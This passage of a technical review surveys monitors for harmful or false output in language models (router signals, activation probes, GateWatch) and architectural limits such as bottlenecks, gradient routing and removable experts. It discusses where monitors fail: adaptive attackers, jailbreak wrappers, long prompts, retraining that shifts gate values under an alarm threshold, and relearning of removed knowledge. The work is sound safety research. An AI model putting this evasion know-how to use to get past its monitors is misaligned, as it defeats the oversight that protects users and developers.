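The model computes the 24 weights at each sublayer by applying a learned matrix to the streams, so the weights are 24 measurements of a state of 16,384 numbers. The matrix was trained to improve next-token prediction. If the direction that distinguishes a harmful request is orthogonal to all 24 rows of the matrix, the weights will not respond to it. Gates can make information easier to find, but they can't contain any that the streams lack. A probe on the same streams can learn any of the 24 measurements, or a better one.

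Routing that hardly varies between inputs would be even less useful for monitoring. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, most tokens in a passage favour the same stream at a given sublayer, and replacing the early mixing matrices with fixed averages barely raised perplexity. This suggests that the routing weights would reveal little about a particular request, but Zhao and colleagues used ordinary web text and standard benchmarks and did not look at harmful behaviour.

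The inference also has gaps. Winner consistency tracks only which stream has the largest weight, so it doesn't change when that stream's share rises from 0.55 to 0.75. It compares tokens within one passage, so two passages could favour different streams and both score 1. The experiment with fixed matrices shows that variation in the matrices matters little for predicting text, but a classifier might still be able to extract information from that variation.

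No one appears to have tested whether residual gates or depth weights can detect harmful or false output. The closest thing to a test is a pair of heatmaps in GateSkip, which show high gate values for "chemical weapon" on a single prompt. The published detectors that use routing rely on expert routers, which are a different kind of gate.

### Detectors built on expert routers

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router scores small MLPs, called experts, for each token. The scores determine which few experts run and how much each contributes. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) summarises a prompt by the share of its routing that goes to each expert in each layer. For a model with 16 layers of 64 experts each, this "routing signature" has 1,024 numbers.

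Expert router values should vary more with content than residual gate values do. Choosing 8 of 64 experts allows about 4.4 billion combinations per layer, and each combination applies different weights to the token, whereas the four residual streams all feed the same sublayer. Successful monitoring with router values is therefore only weak evidence that residual gate values would work for monitoring.

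The evidence on routers is mixed. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared how often Mixtral 8x7B selected each expert on benign and harmful prompts. The model used most experts for both, and the selection rates differed only modestly.

Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteScan*, obtained much stronger results with a trained classifier. They wanted to let an outside auditor check a service without seeing what its users write. Their detector uses the number of processor threads that the hardware assigns to each expert while the model reads the prompt, which closely follows the number of tokens sent to that expert. They trained it on several collections of harmful prompts and tested it on a collection it had not seen. Across four models and two types of graphics processor, the AUROC was between 0.919 and 0.999. (AUROC is the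 probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance.)

Both results can be right, because a classifier adds up many small differences. Suppose harmful and benign prompts differ by 0.3 standard deviations in their use of one expert. A classifier that uses only that expert has an AUROC of 0.58. With a hundred such experts that vary independently, the AUROC rises to 0.98.

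It is less clear what the RouteScan classifier learned. Lv and colleagues made each benign prompt by replacing the harmful words in a harmful one and keeping the phrasing. This controls for sentence structure, but the words still differ, so a list of suspicious words might work as well as the classifier. In a further test, the benign prompts were plain, while the harmful ones came in jailbreak wrappers, which are framings that attackers use to get past a model's safety training. A classifier could pass that test by recognising the wrappers. Neither test compares a classifier trained on routing data with a probe on the model's states.

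The thread counts also reveal some of a prompt's content. A classifier could partly distinguish prompts about cancer from other prompts using the counts, with an AUROC of 0.746 on kinds of request it had not seen in training. Attempts to reconstruct medical prompts from the counts recovered no names, dates or other exact details.

*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) combines routing signals with scores from hidden states and attention to detect false statements. The table gives the AUROC for whole answers, averaged over five sets of questions. HaluNet is an earlier detector that uses hidden states and output probabilities.

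| Signal | OLMoE-1B-7B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|
| Router entropy (how undecided the router is) | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Entropy of expert use over the answer | 0.613 | 0.884 |
| Effective number of experts | 0.685 | 0.784 |
| Hidden-state score | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| All signals combined | 0.882 | 0.912 |
| HaluNet | 0.851 | 0.901 |

No single routing signal was reliable in both models. Router entropy, for example, was slightly higher on false answers in OLMoE but clearly lower on them in Gemma 4, so a threshold from one model would fail in the other. The detector that combined all the signals did best, but comparing it with single signals does not show how much routing adds beyond the hidden states.

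A detector could also score well just by checking whether a reference text was present, because the model answered each training question once with the text and once without it, and made more mistakes without it. This shortcut cannot fully explain the results, since the best version still scored 0.83 to 0.97 on the three test sets that had no reference texts.

Collecting the signals also took far more computing than simple logging would. Generation took about 2.5 times as long, probably because several signals require each active expert's separate output.

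### Probes on the model's states

The monitors that AI companies have deployed read the states directly. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google drew on their findings for the probes it now runs in Gemini. Checking a prompt with a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as checking it with a language model.

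Combining the scores of single tokens into one decision turned out to be the hard part:

| Probe | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention-weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
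| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |

A harmful request of 100 tokens inside 900,000 tokens of code contributes only 1/9,000 of an average, so the averaging probe missed nearly all the long attacks. The moving average, which Anthropic researchers proposed in 2025, finds the request but also raises many false alarms, because a long prompt offers many chances for a high score. The selected probe takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. The designer of a gate monitor would also have to choose how to combine values across tokens. RouteScan's counts, which add up over the whole prompt, would dilute a short request just as the averaging probe does.

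The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a system that uses a linear probe to screen every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Flagged exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In over 1,700 hours of attempts to bypass it, no tester found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

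### GateWatch

*GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) builds short logical rules from the features of sparse autoencoders. Each feature counts as on or off, and the gates are the operations AND, OR, XOR and NOT, not routing weights or learned multipliers. A rule might flag a message as spam if it contains an offer and does not end with a person's name.

They compared these rules with ordinary probes on 24 classification tasks in Gemma-2-9B:

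| Monitor | Mean accuracy | Memory per probe |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe on the model's states | 83.84% | 987 KiB |
| Probe on all 16,384 autoencoder features | 81.66% | 115,261 KiB |
| GateWatch, at most five gates | 80.49% | 26 KiB |

GateWatch's rules used only 3.8 features on average. GateWatch scored 1.17 points below the autoencoder probe, a difference within the statistical uncertainty, but the comparison favours GateWatch because its rules could use every token and all 42 layers, while the other probes used only the last token at layer 20. When limited to that token and layer, GateWatch reached 74.02%, 7.64 points below the autoencoder probe.

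The loss comes mainly from using so few features. When Spanioli and David gave the selected features to more flexible classifiers, accuracy stayed between 80.39% and 80.61%. The rules beat the autoencoder probe by 2.57 points on tasks that depend on which concepts appear in a text, such as spotting spam, but trailed it by 5.58 points on tasks that depend on how statements relate to one another. Detecting many kinds of misuse probably depends on these relations too, since the same technical terms occur in an attack and in a defence against it.

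A few numbers can support a useful monitor if they track relevant concepts, but residual gates are not guaranteed to do so. The evidence for GateWatch is also limited, because its tests used fixed benchmarks and no live traffic.

### A test for gate monitors

The Gemini study offers a good model for testing gates. Its training, validation and test sets share no prompts, and the test sets include kinds of prompt, such as very long ones, that the probes never saw in training. A comparable test of residual gates could run as follows:

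1. Train three classifiers on the same labelled examples: one on the gates, one on the streams at the same sublayers and tokens, and one on both. The gates are worth using if they match the stream probe at lower cost, need fewer examples, or hold up better on new kinds of input. As GateWatch's 7.64 points show, unequal access can hide most of a gap.
2. Add cheap baselines that see only the text or the output. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that, above 410 million parameters, a model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations as well as activation probes did, or better.
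3. Match the harmless examples to the harmful ones in topic, length and wrapping. Then replace each gate value with that gate's average for the same vocabulary item. If the detector works as well as before, it has learned which words occur and nothing about their context.
4. Choose the threshold on validation data, then test on whole tasks and attack methods that were absent from training.
5. Train the model further and repeat the test, first with the old detector and then with a refitted one.

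Gates are especially vulnerable in the last step, because further training can lower a gate and enlarge the write to compensate. If harmful requests typically bring a write weight to 1.3 and an alarm sounds above 1.2, lowering the weight by a fifth and enlarging the write to match would keep the alarm from sounding without changing the model's behaviour. This change wouldn't affect a probe on the stream, although other changes could break the probe.

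### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor mostly raises false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose it detects 90% of harmful requests, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are correct.

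The same arithmetic applies to the published error rates:

| Monitor | Detected | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Selected Gemini probe, short prompts | 91.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| RouteScan, lowest AUROC | 86% | 17% | 0.05% |

The last two rows do not show which method is better. RouteScan was tested on harmless prompts that were near copies of harmful ones, so it would probably raise false alarms less often on ordinary traffic. The Gemini probe's false-alarm rate also rose to 6.7% on harmless questions about cybersecurity.

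The monitor in the example would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 11,000 harmless requests for half of its alarms to be right. An AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, so it does not show whether a detector can keep false alarms that rare. A test should measure the detection rate at a false-alarm rate the operator can accept.

A monitor that scores every token needs a lower false-positive rate. If it wrongly flags 1% of tokens, independently of one another, and a single flagged token is enough to raise an alarm, it will raise one on about 63% of harmless 100-token answers.

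The usual remedy is to check each alarm with a second, slower classifier. Suppose it confirms 90% of the correct alarms in the example and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms are correct. This calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probes and their separate classifiers picked up partly different signals, which helps. A gate monitor could also serve as a first stage that takes little compute, but it would have to miss few harmful requests, because the second stage checks only the requests that the first flags.

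## Using gates and bottlenecks to limit what passes

A monitor, whether it uses gates or states, can only act on content it has learned to recognise, while a limit on what passes would also restrict unrecognised content. Most gates in language models may not provide such a limit, because they only change the size of a signal, and a smaller signal can carry just as much information.

### Scaling and limiting

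Suppose two inputs give one coordinate the values 3 and 5. A fixed gate of 0.01 turns these into 0.03 and 0.05, and a later layer can recover the original values by multiplying by 100. In exact arithmetic, any fixed gate other than zero can be reversed like this, and the next sublayer's normalisation often does much of the rescaling. A training penalty that pushes gate values down, as in GateSkip, therefore doesn't limit information.

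Rounding changes this only in some places. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps about the same relative precision for large and small numbers, so shrinking a number on its own loses very little, but adding it to a much larger number can erase it. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers, so adding 0.3 to a stream coordinate of 200 leaves it at 200. Adding 0.3 to a coordinate of 0.5 gives about 0.8, as it should. A designer can't rely on such losses, because training can move the signal to a coordinate where the values are small.

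Reliably limiting the information that passes through a connection requires multiplying the signal by exactly zero, using fewer dimensions, rounding values coarsely or adding noise. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the designer has to use a hard threshold or delete the component. Whether a gate opens must not depend on the input, because the pattern of 64 input-dependent gates can pass 64 bits even when the signals they scale are constant.

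### How many bits get through

For added noise there is an exact bound. If a signal has an average power (mean square) of at most S per dimension, and independent Gaussian noise has power N, each dimension can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

When the signal and noise have equal power, the bound is ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits per dimension. A gate of 0.1 applied before the noise is added reduces the signal's amplitude to a tenth and its power to a hundredth, so the bound falls to ½ log₂ 1.01 ≈ 0.0072 bits. Over 4,096 dimensions, that is about 29 bits per token at that point in the network.

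| Limit on a state of 4,096 numbers | Most it can carry per token |
|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, no other limit | 65,536 bits |
| Four possible values per number | 8,192 bits |
| Noise with the same power as the signal | 2,048 bits |
| All but 32 of the 16-bit numbers deleted | 512 bits |
| Gate of 0.1, followed by the same noise | 29 bits |

The noise has to be added after the gate. If it is added before, the gate shrinks signal and noise together and the bound stays at 2,048 bits. The signal's power also needs a fixed cap. Without one, training can make the signal ten times as large, which cancels the gate's effect and raises the bound from 29 bits back to 2,048. Normalising the state immediately before the gate, with no learned gain, caps the power.

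Identifying one token from GPT-2's vocabulary takes up to 15.6 bits, so 29 bits are enough for almost two arbitrary tokens. This bound rules out copying a long document through a single token's state but still allows a one-bit message such as "this is a test", because it limits the number of bits regardless of their meaning. The limit applies per token, so a text of 1,000 tokens can carry up to about 29,000 bits.

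### Every path counts

The calculation covers one place in the network. Suppose a designer puts the gate and the noise on a branch:

x_{l+1} = x_l + 0.1 F(x_l) + noise

where the noise is as strong as the branch's ungated output. The branch's term is now hard to read, but x_l arrives alongside it with a coefficient of 1. If the noise is small compared with x_l, a later sublayer can still read x_l and may be able to compute F again. The limit has to apply to the whole state, including the skip path.

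In a model with several streams, a bottleneck has to apply to all of them. Two streams that pass 29 bits each can pass 58 together, and one unrestricted stream removes the limit. Some designs also have connections that jump over many layers, which noise on the current state doesn't affect. In attention residuals, a sublayer can read the stored output of any earlier one, and in *SATFormer* every later layer can use the first layer's attention values.

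Attention can also bypass the bottleneck. If the noise acts on every token's state after layer 10, attention in layer 11 can still combine the information left in 501 tokens, up to about 14,700 bits. To keep one passage's content from reaching a later token, the designer must block attention between them at every layer, along with routes through intermediate tokens and the memory of any recurrent sublayer. Text that the model writes is another route, since it re-enters the model at the first layer.

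Information theory expresses the requirement through mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the average number of bits that knowing Y reveals about X. According to the data processing inequality, if X can influence Y only through M, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; M)

A skip connection around a bottleneck lets information bypass it. Lee and Bajić (2021), in *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets*, measured this effect in a 23-layer image network that marks cell nuclei in microscope pictures. A U-Net first narrows the image to a coarse representation and then widens it again, while skip connections carry detail from the first half to the second. After 10,000 passes through the training data, the estimated information about the output was only about 1.5 bits at layer 11, near the narrow middle. At layer 14, where a skip connection from layer 5 joins, it was about 3 bits, the highest in the network.

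Such estimates need care because they depend on the noise the estimator assumes, which the network doesn't have. The retraining experiment is firmer evidence. Without the outermost skip connection, the network matched the original's accuracy in about the same time. Without the outer two, it needed about 8,000 passes instead of 2,000 to 3,000. Without the outer three, it still hadn't caught up after 10,000. In this network, the skip connections carried the detail missing from the narrow middle, so the middle did not limit what reached the output.

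### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model is meant to make the restricted path readable. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers that first predict concepts people have names for, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the species from those concepts alone, with no skip path around them. They tested the design by having a person correct wrong concepts, which improved the final predictions. The networks had tens of millions of parameters, and their accuracy was close to that of ordinary classifiers.

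The concepts usually reach the second stage as probabilities, which leaves room for extra information. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.91 both mean "probably a yellow wing", but the difference between them could encode the bird's size. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that learned concepts carry information beyond what their names describe, and that the obvious remedies don't fully work. Even rounding each probability to yes or no may leave plenty of room, because the bird classifier's 112 concepts can still pass up to 112 bits, and naming one of 200 species takes only 7.6 bits.

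Named concepts rarely cover everything a task needs, so some designers add a side path of unlabelled numbers. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi et al., 2022) adds one so that the model doesn't have to encode the missing information in its concept probabilities. But eight unlabelled 16-bit numbers can hold 128 bits, enough to identify the species without using the concepts. If that happens, correcting a concept no longer changes the answer. An analyst can test for this by swapping in another image's concepts while leaving the side path unchanged, and by training a decoder on the side path.

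### Gradient routing

Gradient routing applies the gate to the training update instead of the signal. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, compute

y = m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(a)

where a is a layer's output, m is a mask chosen according to the training example, and stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. In the forward pass y equals a, whatever the mask. During training, the mask determines which parts of the network learn from which data. Afterwards the developer can delete the part that learned the unwanted material, which is an exact zero.

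The clearest check used a small network that compresses handwritten digits to 32 numbers and reconstructs them. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the rest, with a penalty on large values. They then trained a separate decoder on each half. The decoder trained on the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same blurred image for every digit from 0 to 4. This tests whether the information is present, so it is stronger than showing that the network no longer uses it.

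In a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed updates for the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. The output directions for related words, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", also aligned with that coordinate, although the researchers had not routed updates for those words. Adding a number to the coordinate steered the model towards writing about California. This shows that the coordinate represents the topic, but other coordinates may also represent it.

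The spread to related words is an example of what the researchers call absorption. Once part of a network has learned a useful feature from labelled examples, that part also helps predict similar unlabelled ones, which reduces the pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same feature. In a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories, the researchers tried to remove knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of those stories were labelled, deleting the routed part worked better than filtering out the labelled stories before training. When all of them were labelled, filtering held up best against retraining on 64 such stories. Routing also worsened predictions on the other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers routed.

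The drawback was clearer in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, where the researchers routed 20 virology words to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on virology text. Brief further training on web text repaired most of the general damage. After they also retrained the model on two virology examples, its loss was still 0.18 above the original on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text.

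### Leaks in the training updates

Gradients also follow several paths, and masking one may not block the others. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that masking the gradient at a layer's output, as above, still lets unwanted data update some of the weights meant for general knowledge. Their method masks the weight updates directly. In each transformer block, data labelled as unwanted can update only 64 MLP units and one of the 32 attention heads. The model also processes some of the general data with those parts set to zero, so it learns to work without them.

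One experiment tested how much unwanted knowledge still leaked into the rest of the model. It used a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted material. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the model with its Spanish parts removed was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore about 0.7% of the missed tokens. It fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

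Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. To test the removal, they retrained the model on biology until it matched an ordinary model, which took 92 million biology tokens. A model trained on data strictly filtered to exclude biology and related subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, needed the same number. A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of chosen topics, needed only 13 million. Using Shilov and colleagues' method was equivalent to losing about 5% to 6% of the training compute.

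These methods limit what the weights store, not what passes through them at run time. Shilov and colleagues expect that users could still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, as happens with filtered models.

### Removable modules and experts

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small MLP for each restricted subject beside the main MLP in every layer:

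output = Σ m_i E_i(input)

E_i is one of the MLPs, and m_i is a switch set to 0 or 1. The main MLP is always on. Each extra MLP learns mainly from data on its own subject. Switching it off is meant to leave roughly the same model as training without that data. In an 800-million-parameter model, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

The shared parts still learn something about these subjects, partly by design. In the 800-million-parameter model, half of the updates from restricted data also reach the shared parts. The measure of this learning is the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. In a 26-million-parameter test on stories, it was 0.61 for one removed topic, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without such stories. General language skill helps with every topic, so a value well above zero is compatible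 with successful removal.

With half the labels missing, the removed subjects in the 800-million-parameter model scored 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. With complete labels, the method roughly matched filtering, as did small adapters trained separately for each subject. Its results stayed close to those of filtering up to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers ran the two largest sizes only once. They tested the removal by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of each removed subject, which they describe as a limited attack. They did not study how instruction training affects the separation.

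Gradually raising a module's switch from 0 to 1 restored performance on its subject to the ordinary model's level and left general performance unchanged. This is convenient for a company that serves both versions, but it also means that a small multiplier is not a secure limit, because anyone who has the weights could raise a switch from 0.01 to 1. A public release therefore has to omit the module.

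Building such a model requires training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead start from finished mixture-of-experts models. They add eight experts to every layer, train the router to send hazardous text to those experts, and then delete the added experts. Their results for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-35B-A3B show the drawback of leaving a path uncut. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

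| Version | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same model with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |

Deleting the experts removed only about a third of the score above chance. The rest came from the original experts and from parts that the relocation had not changed, such as attention. RMU then suppressed much of what was left. Putting the experts back restored almost the whole score, so they hold the knowledge, but deleting them is not enough to remove it. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts left the score at 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%.

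Jin and colleagues say that their method is the only one tested whose removal survives later fine-tuning. After 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction training, their Qwen model scored 42.8% on WMDP-Bio, while a model treated only with RMU scored 78.3%. But they deleted the new experts after this fine-tuning, which only the developer can do, because the public version has no such experts to absorb the updates. Their test of fine-tuning after deletion is a better guide to what would happen to a released model. In that test, the score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, even though the training data left out the life sciences.

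### Sparse wiring

Another approach is to leave out most connections. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each unit reads from and writes to only a few others. For simple tasks on code, such as choosing the closing quotation mark, they pruned the model to the small circuit the task needs and checked that circuit by ablating the rest of the model.

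Limiting what passes through a network requires listing every path, and sparse wiring makes that easier. It does not limit how much each path carries, so 100 remaining connections with 16-bit signals can still pass 1,600 bits. Sparser weights also made models less capable at a given size, and it was difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Streams with different objectives

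Models with several residual streams seem to offer separate places to store different kinds of information. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) gave different streams different training objectives. They added two or four streams to ModernBERT, a text encoder, in versions with roughly 150 and 400 million parameters. Half the streams fed a search method that matches words, and the other half fed one that matches meaning.

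With four streams, this raised the average search score from 0.441 to 0.453 in the smaller model and from 0.457 to 0.475 in the larger one. The smaller model did worse on four of the 13 datasets, including HotpotQA, where its score fell from 0.572 to 0.523.

The separation is much less certain than the gain. In the last layers, the cosine similarity between streams with different objectives fell to about 0.26, while streams that shared an objective stayed at 0.99. But linear CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotations, stayed close to 1 for the streams with different objectives. Both results are possible if one stream holds a rotated copy of the other, in which case a decoder could find the same content in both.

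The gates show a route between the two groups of streams. In the last layers, the MLPs read mainly from the word-matching streams and wrote mainly to the meaning-matching ones. Retraining with the mixing matrices set to the identity kept the gain but could not isolate the streams, because every sublayer can still read from one stream and write to another. Agarwal and colleagues inspected similarities, gradients and gates, but did not remove a stream or train a decoder to look for one objective's content in the other's streams. Isolating the two groups would require separate sublayers for each, which would give up most of the benefit of sharing a network.

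### What the checks covered

| Design | Largest model | How researchers checked the separation |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Tens of millions of parameters | Correcting concepts |
| Cloud and colleagues | 0.7 billion | Decoding for digits; ablation and retraining for text |
| Shilov and colleagues | 0.25 billion | Ablation and retraining |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Ablation and retraining |
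| Jin and colleagues | 35 billion, 3 billion active per token | Ablation and retraining |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Ablation |
| Agarwal and colleagues | About 0.4 billion | Inspection |

Only the digit experiment used a decoder to look for information that should have been absent. The ablations show that a model performs worse without a component, but the knowledge may survive elsewhere in a form the model doesn't use. Retraining is a harder test because it can bring such knowledge back into use, but its result depends on how much data the attacker has. None of the main tests of these language models measured how many bits can still pass at run time.

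### The case for architectural limits, and the case against

Once a developer deletes an expert, no prompt can activate it, whereas an attacker can evade a monitor by rephrasing a request. If noise limits how much information every path can carry, the maximum number of bits also holds whatever the model has learned, so developers can trust the limit without interpreting the model's states. Absorption also helps with stored knowledge, because developers will never label every hazardous document.

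The main objection is that wanted and unwanted content must pass through the same paths. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the lost score when the target was hazardous biology. Knowledge supplied in the prompt is even harder to restrict. A model that can summarise a long document has to carry its content to the answer, and the same capacity will carry instructions for making a weapon. A bound tight enough to block the instructions would also prevent the summary.

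This objection seems decisive against limiting information at run time in a general-purpose assistant, but it is weaker against removing a narrow body of stored knowledge. Limits are also practical where a component has little to communicate. A program that sorts messages into 16 categories needs to pass on only 4 bits per message, and a designer can enforce that limit by giving the program no other output.
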